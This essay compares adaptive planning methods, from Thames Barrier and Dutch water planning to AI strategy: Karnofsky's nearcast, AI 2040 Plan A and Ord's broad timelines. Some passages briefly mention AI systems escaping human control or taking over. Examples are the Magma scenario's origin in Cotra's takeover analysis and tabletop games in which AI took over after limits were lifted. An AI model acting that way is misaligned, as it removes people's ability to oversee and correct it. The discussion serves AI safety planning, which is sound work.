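The upstream deadline moved mainly because operators were closing the Barrier more often. Frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance, and Brand and Haigh put the limit at an average of 50 a year. Higher walls upstream would let operators leave the gates open during higher tides. The London Climate Change Partnership points out that the sea had risen at about the rates in the original plan, so sea-level rise gave no reason to change the 2070 date.

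The other changes concern lead times. The agency brought forward the choice of a replacement to leave enough time for planning and approval, allowing 30 years between the decision and a working structure instead of the original 20. Downstream, planning takes 10 to 15 years, so work towards the 2040 deadline should start between 2025 and 2030, even with no time allowed for construction. Under the old estimate, it could have waited until 2035. The planners had underestimated how long planning and approval take, which is probably easy to do in other fields too.

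The update also shows the benefit of not choosing too soon. In 2012, the planners favoured either upgrading the Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. When the agency reviewed the economics, it found much smaller differences between the options, so it kept all of them open, including flood storage and a barrier at Gravesend Reach. It will reassess them by 2030.

In August 2026, however, the *Financial Times* reported that the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений* relays the story, in which unnamed officials say that heavy use has worn the structure out faster and hindered repairs. They expect closures to reach the maintenance limit of 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for higher walls upstream.

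This account repeats anonymous claims second-hand, but its dates resemble those of a named expert. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, Ivan Haigh warns that the Barrier could reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if operators keep closing it during river floods to keep the tide out and leave room for water coming downstream. He is fairly confident that it can last until 2050 or 2060 if they stop those closures, forecast more accurately and eventually get higher walls.

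If the officials are right, the plan has a lead-time problem. With 30 years between decision and completion, finishing a replacement by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and finishing one by 2050 would have required a decision by 2020. The government could try to build faster, but it would lose some of the time the plan was meant to provide for comparing options.

The number of closures is also hard to interpret, because one bad period can hide the trend in the other years. Closures rose from 4 in the 1980s to 35 in the 1990s and 75 in the 2000s, then appeared to level off at 74 in the 2010s, but 50 of those 74 occurred in 2013–14 alone.

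### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands set up its Delta Programme after a government commission, which began work in 2007, called for action on rising seas. The programme's chair wanted to stay as flexible as possible and avoid lock-in. Haasnoot and colleagues tried out their method on one part of the problem, the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the country with fresh water in dry periods.

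They defined success as a century without floods, with a water shortage about once in ten years and no harm to nature. Their futures included sea-level rise of 35 to 85 cm by 2100 and a population of 12 to 24 million, compared with 16 million at the time. They estimated that current policy would last about 30 years and that small improvements would add another ten. After that, the government could raise the lake's water level slightly using existing structures, which would be enough until 2050–2060, or make larger changes to the lake or to farming that could last beyond 2100.

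The authors then drew the routes that three kinds of people might prefer: those who want government control, those who put the environment and equality first, and those who trust markets and technology. The routes separated later, but all three groups could agree to start with more efficient water use. As in Lempert's argument for agreeing on decisions, they could take the first step without settling their differences.

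The dates were rough estimates based on expert judgement and earlier studies, because no model of the lower Rhine was fast enough to run the many futures needed. Newer model results then suggested that the pathways met a standard of one shortage in a hundred years. Under the much looser standard of one in ten, current policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. A tipping point can therefore be dated only as precisely as its objective is defined.

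The Delta Programme included the case in its guide to "adaptive delta management". The programme's own task is harder because the pathways of different regions affect each other. For example, sending more Rhine water to the IJsselmeer leaves less to hold back salt water in the west.

### Both methods on the same river

*Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) applied both methods to the Waas, an imaginary river based on a branch of the Rhine. The 20 available measures included higher dikes, a wider river bed, floating houses and earlier evacuation alarms. A simulation calculated deaths, flood damage and the cost of the measures over 100 years. The climate, land use, dike strength and the damage from a given flood were uncertain.

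For RDM, the researchers first ran 5,000 futures with no new measures. Flood damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of them. Using scenario discovery, the researchers found that severe climate change combined with urban growth accounted for 91% of these cases. They then tested measures, looked for the remaining failures and improved the plans, until they had evaluated 14 policies in 70,000 runs.

They ended up with adaptive plans. In one, the government builds dikes for a flood expected once in 500 years, and raises them to a once-in-1,000-years standard only if the climate seems to be changing severely. The signpost is the number of days with low water in the river, averaged over 30 years. The plan uses low water because extreme floods are so rare and irregular that a trend in them is very hard to detect, and earlier research on the Rhine had found low flows to be one of the best indicators.

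For DAPP, the researchers used a search algorithm to test 1,000 pathways in 200 futures each, or 200,000 runs. It found 11 pathways that balance cost, damage and deaths differently, and improving on any of them in one respect would mean doing worse in another. The researchers could then map how long each action lasts. A small or medium widening of the river is enough for only a few years, whereas dikes built for a once-in-500-years flood, plus half a metre, last 50 to 75 years. After that, the government can strengthen the dikes further or switch to floating houses.

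| | RDM | DAPP |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 14 policies, each building on the researchers' earlier choices | 1,000 pathways |
| Result | A single adaptive plan | A map of 11 pathways |
| Main insight | Which conditions together cause failure, and so what to watch | How long each action lasts and what can follow it |
| When the plan changes | When an indicator points to severe climate change | When a flood of a set severity has occurred in the past five years |

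The last row matters most in practice. In the pathways, a flood triggers the next action, while the RDM plan can change before any flood happens. This weakness is not inherent to pathways, because the researchers had to specify the rules before the search, and they note that the low-flow signpost could be added to them.

RDM covered far fewer plans and was not guaranteed to find one of the best. Yet its plan was also among the best compromises when Kwakkel and colleagues scored it by the same criteria as the pathways. On this evidence, a few well-chosen rounds of testing can do about as well as a much larger search. However, the comparison used only one imaginary river, which the researchers knew well from earlier work.

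They conclude that the methods complement each other, and describe the failure conditions found by scenario discovery as tipping points in several dimensions. An analyst could use RDM to find what to watch, then build pathways around it, or draw the pathways first and test them with RDM. Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2017) later combined the two methods in *Designing Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways using Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*.

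### Actions that cannot be reversed

An adaptive plan is most useful when planners can act in small steps and learn between them. Some projects don't allow this, such as a tidal barrier, which protects nobody until it is finished. Other actions can be taken in steps but have permanent effects. For example, raising the water level of the IJsselmeer would eliminate shallow water that many species need and that European law protects.

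One response in the water literature is to postpone large actions. Haasnoot and colleagues remove from their map any route that begins with a large action, because the action may never be necessary and will still be available later. Another response is to make changes when a structure needs replacing anyway. If a sluice is due for renewal, engineers can design the new one for a higher or lower lake. To compensate for the lost habitat, Haasnoot and colleagues suggest building islands and new shallow areas.

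These are sensible replies, but keeping an option open also costs money. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* includes land for future defences in an estimated £16.2 billion of spending up to 2100. The total has risen by about 50% since 2012, partly because of inflation and faster wear. If the planners never use some of that land, they will have paid for flexibility they did not need, and others will have gone without it in the meantime. The 2013 paper left comparing the costs and benefits of pathways to later work.

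### Early choices that limit later ones

Even a modest first step can rule out better steps later. For instance, if the Dutch government installed large pumps to keep the IJsselmeer at its present level, it would lose the options for storing more fresh water that depend on a higher lake. Someone who looked only at flood safety might not notice this loss.

Defenders of the method answer that the map is meant to let planners see, before they commit, which transfers would disappear. This is a good answer for the actions on the map, but someone has to think of those actions first, and the number of possible sequences quickly becomes unmanageable. In the IJsselmeer study, the researchers removed routes they considered illogical by hand. A computer can search many more sequences, as in the Waas study, but only among the measures and rules that people give it.

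The Thames plan had a related gap. Its designers prepared carefully for a sea too high for the Barrier, but wear from frequent closures may become the limit first. Regular reviews partly address this by letting people add a tipping point that the original planners missed.

### Institutions that do not act on a trigger

On the Waas, the next measure always follows when its rule applies. Real governments can ignore a trigger, dispute the measurement or wait for the next review. They can also avoid setting a trigger. Haasnoot and colleagues report that policymakers sometimes choose to keep their targets vague, and without a definite target nobody can tell when an action has stopped meeting it. The researchers suggest calculating results for several possible targets, which might at least start a discussion about which one is appropriate.

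They also acknowledge that every adaptive plan has to go through a political process, which they consider another source of deep uncertainty. They advise having the next action ready before the politics are favourable. Public support for expensive water projects tends to be higher in a dry year, and a government with a finished design can use the opportunity. Analysts can also tell politicians how long they can safely postpone a decision. This is useful but may backfire, because a minister who learns that she has until 2040 could leave the decision to her successors.

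Divided responsibility makes delay more likely. According to the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary*, whoever owns a flood wall, embankment or gate must maintain it, and the agency plans upgrades with the owners and local councils. The agency's partners told it that responsibilities needed to be clearer, so the 2023 update assigns tasks more explicitly. It also sets a 2030 deadline for riverside strategies, which should become part of the plans councils must make by law.

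The monitoring has worked. The Environment Agency produced reviews for 2016 and 2021, and its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) records that the agency added a summary of the 15-year review in August 2026. When the evidence supported earlier deadlines, the agency adopted them. But getting all the owners to raise their walls is much harder than changing a date, and the first major deadline for raising them is not until 2040.

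## The case for planning inside one near-term AI future

The Thames planners knew how a higher wall would affect a flood, but Holden Karnofsky, who was looking for AI projects to fund in 2022, often could not tell whether an action would help or do harm. Although he thought AI might make this the most important century in human history, he could recommend few ways to improve the outcome because many actions would help in some scenarios and make things worse in others. For example, a leading company should slow down if the main danger is an AI system that nobody can control, but slowing down may be a mistake if the main danger is a hostile government building the system first.

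A water planner would probably test each action against both possibilities. Karnofsky instead picked one future and described it in enough detail to reason about it.

### Karnofsky's nearcast

He called this a nearcast, after "nowcasts" such as the news site FiveThirtyEight's estimate of who would win an election if it were held that day. Such an estimate is easier to make than a forecast of the real result. He thought it would be excessive to imagine transformative AI arriving today, so he assumed that it arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's.

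The nearcast he published in August 2022 is about Magma, an invented company that he borrowed from Ajeya Cotra's analysis of how AI could take control away from people. He assumes the following:

- Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI soon, say within a year.
- They train it by human feedback on diverse tasks. Roughly, people approve or disapprove of what the system does on many kinds of task, and the training adjusts it to win more approval.
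- Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for safety's sake without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe one in the meantime. It may have a large lead, or its closest rivals may be about as cautious.
- Little else has changed. Researchers still can't say much about what happens inside a model. AI has many commercial uses, but it has not automated science, pushed economic growth above 30% a year or given anyone a decisive advantage over everyone else.

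Magma can delay release by 6 to 24 months, so its managers have to decide which tests and precautions are worth the time. Waiting could do little for safety if a competitor would release the same system immediately, and with unlimited time Magma would have no reason to release anything doubtful.

Two of the assumptions, that transformative AI is a year away and that the world still looks like today's, together imply an extremely fast transition. Karnofsky expected a fast transition, but not that fast, and he thought this was one of the main ways reality would probably differ from the scenario. He kept the assumption because he found a few momentous decisions easier to think about than dozens of small ones, such as whether to release a system slightly more capable and more dangerous than the last. He hoped to extend the analysis to the small decisions later.

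### What Karnofsky hoped to learn, and his doubts

A concrete case gives planners a starting point. Once they know what Magma should do, they can ask which differences between Magma's world and a later one would change that answer.

Karnofsky also hoped that people would learn by asking every so often what they would do if transformative AI were about to arrive, and seeing how their conclusions changed as the world did. He suspected that this might teach them more than continually refining a plan for AI that is 30 years away. He claimed only that AI strategy offers few other sources of feedback, not that this one is good. The feedback is also indirect, since planners may change their conclusions because of new evidence or just because their colleagues have.

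His main reservation was that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that the most impressive human knowledge comes largely from observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later and to deserve much less trust than good natural science. But he thought there was less evidence for this weakness than people claim, partly because past futurists rarely attached probabilities to their predictions. He still wanted more people to try nearcasting.

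Karnofsky thought the hard part was separating details too specific to plan around from themes that would hold in many futures. For example, scientists can be confident that the planet will warm over the coming decades without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day next month. Karnofsky had opinions about which aspects of AI's future belong in each group, but he did not claim that those opinions were well founded. Analysts who use robust decision making have an advantage here because they use a computer search to find which details matter.

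Karnofsky intended to ask later how reality might diverge from the nearcast, but the follow-up posts from that year keep its central assumptions. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) considers how Magma could make its AI safe, again with transformative AI less than a year away. In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky (2022) turns to the use and release of such systems, with Magma again on the verge of building one. He adds a second invented organisation, an international agency called IAIA, and leaves part of the discussion of what to do today to "a future post". Two forecasters who extended the Magma scenario listed the effect of changing its assumptions as a subject for further research. Without that research, readers have little guidance on how much of the advice applies outside the Magma scenario.

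### Why an unlikely early future can deserve more work

Karnofsky's remaining reason is that effort counts most if transformative AI arrives soon. People will have little time to think while events unfold, so what they have worked out beforehand will be worth more. Most of the world will be unprepared, which makes the efforts of the few who did prepare more useful. The world is also most likely to resemble today's if transformative AI arrives early, so a nearcaster's advice is most likely to fit.

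He does not put this into numbers, but a planner could:

weight of a future = its probability × the value, if it happens, of an hour's work done on it now

Suppose a planner gives an early AI future a 20% chance and a late one 80%. She also thinks an hour of work on the early future would do five times as much good, if that future came, as an hour on the late one would do if the late one came. The expected good from an hour's work is then 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for the early future and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the late one. She should spend her next hour on the early future even though she thinks it probably won't happen.

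The early future comes out ahead whenever the multiplier is greater than (1 − p) / p, where p is its probability:

| Probability of the early future | Multiplier it has to exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |

Two people can therefore accept the argument and still set different priorities. Someone who gives an early arrival only a 5% chance should prioritize it only if they believe that work on it is more than 19 times as valuable as work on a later arrival.

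Nobody has measured the multiplier. It depends partly on whether the work can wait. If AI arrives in 2045, people can do much of the preparation in the 2030s, when they will know more about the technology. Some work cannot be postponed, and Toby Ord argues for projects that pay off only over the longer term. The multiplier also depends on whether preparation would make a difference in an early future. Time pressure makes advance work more valuable up to a point, but the work is worth nothing if events move too fast for anyone to use it. The multiplier should also fall as more people work on the early future, assuming they do the most useful things first.

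The two forecasters who extended the Magma scenario estimated something close to this, namely the relative change in AI risk from doubling the effort to reduce it. One said about 3% and the other about 0.4%. They also put Magma's chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and 56%. So even two people who had agreed on the future in some detail differed by a factor of more than seven on how much extra work would achieve in it. If the multiplier is that uncertain, the planner's 5 could easily be a 2, and the late future would then be the better one to plan for.

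The sum also gives work on one future no value in the other. Suppose an hour's work on the early future keeps 30% of its usual value, or 0.3, if AI comes late. That adds 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, which raises the early work's total to 1.24. But if the same work does harm in the late future and has a value of −0.5 there, its total falls to 0.6, less than the 0.8 for work on the late future. Karnofsky began by observing that many actions are of this second kind. The leverage argument is therefore stronger for research and preparation, which seldom do harm if the date turns out wrong, than for laws or treaties, which might.

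### Using a scenario to find faults in a policy

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has another reason for wanting people to plan in a single detailed future, which is to test policy ideas. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed such a test in October 2025. Someone proposing a policy tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is already doing what best serves their interests. If someone isn't, the writer needs to give a reason.

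An author who cannot write such a story should worry, but writing one only meets a minimum standard. The group compares the story to the blueprint and cost estimate in a bid for a building contract. A client would require both, but would not award the contract just because a firm had submitted them.

The group lists several faults that people find in this way:

| Fault | Proposal | Problem that the story exposes |
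|---|---|---|
| Fine words with little content | Develop AGI democratically and multinationally | The author may not know what this would look like in practice |
| A bad analogy | Retrain workers, as in earlier waves of automation | AI may also be able to do the jobs they retrain for |
| Unexamined consequences | Beat China to AGI | The winner may have a year's lead and no idea how to use it |
| Ignored incentives | Sign an international safety agreement | Countries that would otherwise be racing will look for ways out |
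| Inconsistency | Pause before AI programs better than people | Nobody can yet check that the other side has paused |
| Missing the main problem | Make AI developers liable for harm | A company may lose control of its AI before liability has any effect |

The group takes its last example from *AI 2027*. An American company has an AI system that speeds up its research fifty-fold, but the company is unsure whether the system shares its goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company can either continue and risk losing control of the system or stop and lose its lead, and a liability law would change little at that point.

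The group accepts that someone might support liability because of a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI, and that the law could work well in that case. It welcomes an argument about which future is more plausible. This is reasonable, but it means a failed test counts against a policy only in the future the author chose.

The inconsistency in the table came from the group's own work on its next scenario. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that programmed better than people. They realised that a reliable agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. They also changed their priorities for policy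 today.

This is good evidence that the exercise can be useful, because it changed what the writers wanted people to do now. They had in effect discovered a lead time, as someone drawing a pathways map would have. But it is one example, from the people promoting the method, and a careful list of what a pause requires might have revealed the same gap. The recommendation also depends little on the scenario, since verification technology would help in any future where rival countries want to limit AI. People can support early preparation without accepting such a scenario. For example, IFP, an American think tank, finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but much less understanding of its effects, and it still favours some preparation.

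AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing scenarios has drawbacks. Busy policymakers can read a list of principles faster than a story. Readers get stuck on details, because a narrator can't easily write that something happens "with 38% probability". Writers may become more confident without having resolved the parts they glossed over. The group thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring, which means relying too heavily on the scenario one has written. Psychologists have found that people consider an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, and few people imagine a future as thoroughly as someone who has spent months writing about it. Since even a best guess may be unlikely to come true, the group advises proposing policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

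### *AI 2040: Plan A*

AI Futures Project had announced that its next scenario would show how the American government should act, and it published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation instead of a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best people at everything, and also faster and cheaper. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who led the project.

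In the story, the president who takes office after the 2028 election can choose among five plans. Under Plan D, the companies race without restraint. Plan C allows a few months of extra caution, as much as America's lead over China permits, and Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to gain more time. Plan S shuts down advanced AI development. Under Plan A, the two countries ban rapid self-improvement by AI, make companies publish their research methods, let other companies and countries catch up, and arrange for newly built data centres to be destroyed if the deal collapses.

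Kokotajlo explained the plan's premises in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* and in an August interview with Lawfare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario himself, adds technical ones. The main assumptions are these:

- AI becomes the top issue in the 2028 election, and the deal with China follows in 2029.
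- The American government chooses wisely throughout. Other governments follow their own interests and obstruct the United States when it suits them.
- Inspectors can locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and engineers need one to two years to get the monitoring equipment ready.
- A secret project that used the remaining chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.
- In the mid-2030s, developers stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They keep it under control and use it to work out how to make stronger AI safe.

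The authors don't expect all this to happen. According to 80,000 Hours, they give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that the authors' individual estimates range from 3% to 15%, and that they see a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The figures Friedman reports imply about a 2–8% chance that governments make the deal and keep it in good order for ten years.

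Friedman objects that people cannot stress-test a policy by stipulating the political change it depends on. This is a serious criticism by the group's own standard. The group checks whether every actor is following their incentives, but the scenario exempts the American government, on which the plan depends most. Some exemption is unavoidable, because any adviser has to imagine that the client takes the advice, but this one has to last through at least two more presidential elections after the deal.

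Alexander defends the plan with an old argument that real political change comes in crises, when whoever has a plausible plan ready has an advantage. Kokotajlo similarly says that governments will muddle through anyway, but will do it better if they have thought through the possibilities. He told Lawfare that people who prefer to muddle through should also describe what that would look like. If the plan is useful as preparation, a low probability matters less, but readers then need to know which parts would still be useful if the rest doesn't happen.

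### What a single future can hide

In the Inland Empire study, the computer search found driving forces that four handwritten scenarios had missed. Someone who writes just one scenario is even more likely to miss something, because everything the plan relies on is true in that scenario. *AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, raises the same concern about AI policy. It describes five paths AI could take, from a plateau to a rapid takeoff, and warns that policymakers who bet heavily on one will be unprepared for the others.

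The AI Futures Project's answer is to write more scenarios. It deliberately uses a different default date each time, which is one reason it chose 2030 for Plan A after *AI 2027*. The year 2030 was also Larsen's median, while Kokotajlo considered it late. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up from the team, calls for detailed scenarios of rival plans and for versions of Plan A that change any of its listed assumptions. One version would address Tom Davidson's criticism that the computing power built up during the slowdown is "dry tinder", which companies could quickly redirect to a race if the rules broke down. In that version, governments would mainly limit computing power rather than improvements in algorithms.

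The group's best reply, also in the follow-up, is that most competing proposals are abstract so that they can fit many possible futures, and nobody has worked through their trade-offs in even one. They may contain difficulties or contradictions that their proponents have never had to face. Analysts who test plans against many futures also need a definite plan to test, as in the Boston example. A vague commitment to international cooperation cannot fail a test, because nobody knows what it would involve. Writing a scenario is one way to make a plan specific enough to test, though analysts still have to test it under other assumptions.

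The group has done some of this in about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most start between 2027 and 2030, a few months before AI automates AI research. In about ten, the United States and China have already informally agreed to try something like Plan A. Those games went better on average, which is unsurprising because the organisers had removed one of the largest obstacles. The person playing the AIs also sometimes decided whether they were on humanity's side. The failures are more informative. In about two games, governments limited computing power but did not make research transparent, and they learned little about safety. A new administration then lifted the limits, and AI took over.

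That sequence resembles the result of scenario discovery. But a hundred games played by people, mostly from similar starting points, cover far fewer combinations than a computer search, and nobody can rerun a game with only one input changed.

The rival plans have also received less attention than Plan A. In a reply to readers of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one of its authors said the short scenarios for the other plans were less detailed and ended ambiguously. Another reply said Plan S might even be better than Plan A. Readers therefore can't tell whether Plan A looks stronger because it is better or because its authors spent more time solving its problems.

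Kokotajlo has said what would change his mind. If countries could make stable agreements that last for decades, he would favour something closer to a shutdown. If a ten-year slowdown required America simply to trust the Chinese government, he would want a faster plan. These conditions resemble signposts, but they lack triggers because he does not say what evidence would be enough.

Plan A assumes that the deal begins in 2029, which would be too late if AI research is automated in 2027, as the group forecast in November 2026. Kokotajlo had partly anticipated this problem in July, when he said he would now have the United States regulate its own companies first, in case a breakthrough came during negotiations with China. The advice to develop verification technology early still applies, but if that takes one to two years, even a programme started in November 2026 would finish only between late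 2027 and late 2028.

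## The case for weighing AI futures by probability

A verification programme that a government starts in 2026 would come too late if companies automate AI research in 2027, but it may be one of the most useful things the government began that year if they automate it in 2035. A planner who assumes a single future considers only one of these cases. To decide whether to start the programme, she has to judge how likely each case is. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people should plan for advanced AI in general this way.

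### Broad timelines

Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive should cover a wide range of dates. People in AI safety call these forecasts "timelines" and usually argue about whether they are short or long. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves roughly a 10% chance that it arrives sooner and a 10% chance that it arrives later. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because it is roughly the deadline for making AI safe.

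One of his reasons is that smart, well-informed people still disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that hardly any of the others see the matter more clearly. The other reason is that the forecasters themselves are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI early. When Ord wrote, in March 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely single year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but his median was 2030 and his 80% interval stretched from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divides this forecast by American presidential term:

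| Presidential term | Kokotajlo's probability |
|---|---|
| Current | 28% |
| Next | 35% |
| The one after that | 13% |
| Any later term | 24% |

A planner who prepared only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Kokotajlo's group has since shifted much of its probability to earlier dates, but its November forecast still leaves a 35–65% chance that similar AI arrives in 2028 or later.

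Ord suggests that averaging several experts' distributions is a reasonable approach. For example, if three experts put the chance of AI within five years at 60%, 20% and 10%, the average is 30%. A researcher who works on deep uncertainty might object that none of the three believes 30%, and that giving them equal weight is itself a judgement. Ord treats the experts' disagreement as evidence that nobody knows, which a wide distribution can express. The dispute is partly about how much other people's opinions should count, and some forecasters barely adjust for them.

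A government should not respond to a broad distribution by picking whichever date it likes. Ord compares a minister who does this to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more, the mayor needs an evacuation plan now and should also start earthworks that could divert the lava later. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because the uncertainty about AI will probably last until events are under way, when only crude responses are left.

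### Hedging against an early arrival, or betting on it

Hedging, in Ord's sense, means putting somewhat more work into preparing for an early arrival of AI than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least ready if AI comes soon. Betting means acting as though it will come soon. If an early arrival has a 20% chance, a field that devotes 40% of its effort to that case is hedging, and one that devotes 95% is betting.

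Ord thinks governments hedge far too little. He worries that people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging into betting, although he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is doing. He has noticed many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. This is weak evidence, since urgent work may attract more appeals. A count of projects by the date at which they would produce results would be more convincing.

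In a 2026 interview that Wiblin summarises in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recommends that individuals specialise instead of each hedging, but that they don't all choose the same period, so that somebody is working on every plausible one. He thinks someone who can achieve a lot this year should do so, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't drop it because AI might arrive first.

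People who focus on an early arrival may also plan for the wrong kind of world. Ord expects that if transformative AI arrives in 2028, the American president and the leading companies will be the same as today, and the technology much the same. By 2035, a burst bubble may have ruined those companies, and export controls may have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry. Unemployment could have made strict regulation popular. He therefore advises people who take late arrival seriously to be warier of plans that depend on today's circumstances, and more open to plans that would fail in today's world. He also thinks they should avoid claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

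In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees with much of it but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He gives full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. Besides the usual argument that early work has more leverage, he thinks AI is more dangerous if it arrives early. He also thinks work aimed at an early arrival mostly remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival transfers less well to an early one. If he is right, focusing on an early arrival sacrifices much less than Ord fears.

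### Projects that take years to pay off

Founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department achieves little in the first few years. But such projects can compound, because the people they bring in bring in others. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also cites AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was trying to found ten years ago and that now has hundreds of practitioners.

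The risk is that AI arrives before the project pays off. If the project is worthless in that case, then:

expected value = value if it pays off in time × probability that AI arrives later than that

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within that time. A new book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. To match a quick project that is sure to have its effect in time, the book has to be only 1.25 times as good. For someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of coming first, the book has to be twice as good, and at 80%, five times as good. Ord considers such multiples fairly common, since a person's best option is often several times better than the second best.

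He acknowledges that direct work is worth more today, because few people work on AI safety now and more probably will later. In some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Weighing both, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time. He therefore claims only that the field probably undervalues slow projects, not that they are usually the best option.

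His examples may make slow projects look better than they are, because Giving What We Can and AI governance both succeeded. A fair estimate of the value of founding something also has to include the organisations that closed and the fields that nobody joined.

### Three plans on one table

Ord's approach requires probabilities, whereas the methods from water planning are supposed to work when people can't agree on any. A small example with illustrative scores shows how far planners can get without them. Suppose a foundation is choosing between three plans for AI safety:

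- Plan A puts everything into preparing for an early arrival.
- Plan B puts everything into long-term capacity, such as training people and building institutions.
- Plan C splits the money.

"Early" means before 2031, "middle" means from 2031 to 2038, and "late" means after that. Higher scores are better.

| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Worst score | Largest regret | Futures in which it scores at least 55 |
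|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 55 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 2 |
| C | 45 | 50 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 1 |

The worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the plan whose worst score is highest. Under this rule, the foundation should choose C. The rule makes sense when a bad result would be ruinous, but it ignores everything except each plan's worst score. A plan that scored 21 in all three futures would rank above both A and B, even though it would score 69 points lower than B in the late future.

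C also does best on regret, the shortfall from the best available plan in the same future. Its largest regret is 35, in the late future, where it scores 55 against B's 90. The largest regret is 70 for A and 60 for B.

A satisficing rule can lead to a different choice. If the foundation requires a score of 55 and prefers the plan that reaches it in the most futures, it should choose B. If it lowers the requirement to 45, it should choose C, which passes in all three futures. At 60, A and B pass in one future each and C passes in none. Because the choice can depend on the required score, the foundation needs a reason for the score it sets. Water agencies often have one, such as a legal limit, but no equivalent legal limit exists for the safety of advanced AI.

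Without probabilities, the foundation can therefore justify either B or C. It can rule out any plan that is worse than another in every future, but none of the three plans meets that condition.

### What someone would have to believe

The last rule is expected value. Let p be the probability of an early arrival, and suppose the rest is shared equally between middle and late. The plans' expected values are then:

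- A: 70p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 40p
- B: 10p + 72.5(1 − p) = 72.5 − 62.5p
- C: 45p + 52.5(1 − p) = 52.5 − 7.5p

B is best when p, the probability of an early arrival, is below about 36%, C between 36% and 47%, and A above 47%. As in the carbon tax study, the analysis uses probabilities only at the end, to show the foundation what it would have to believe to prefer one plan to another. Two people who put p at 10% and 30% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should choose B. If they put it at 30% and 50%, they should choose different plans, so they still need to discuss how likely an early arrival is.

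Real forecasts favour different options. Ord's figures imply roughly 20% for early, 30% for middle and 50% for late, which gives B an expected value of 63.5, C 51.5 and A 36. Greenblatt's 50% would narrowly favour A, with 50 against 48.75 for C. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt was forecasting the automation of AI research, which might come somewhat before transformative AI in Ord's sense.

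The thresholds also depend on how the remaining probability is divided:

| If AI does not come early | B is best when p is | C is best when p is | A is best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| It comes in the middle period | Below 12.5% | 12.5–29% | Above 29% |
| Middle and late are equally likely | Below 36% | 36–47% | Above 47% |
| It comes late | Below 50% | 50–58% | Above 58% |

Someone who thinks AI has a 40% chance of arriving early could reasonably choose any of the three plans, depending on when she expects it otherwise. People debating short timelines discuss that later date much less, although it can matter as much as the chance of an early arrival.

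Greenblatt's claim about transfer also affects which plan is best. Suppose early work keeps more of its value, so that A scores 50 in the middle future and 40 in the late one. A then becomes the best plan at any p above about 31%, and C is never the best. So two people with the same forecast could choose different plans because they disagree about transfer. That disagreement may be easier to settle than one about forecasts, since researchers can check how useful past work aimed at short timelines still is.

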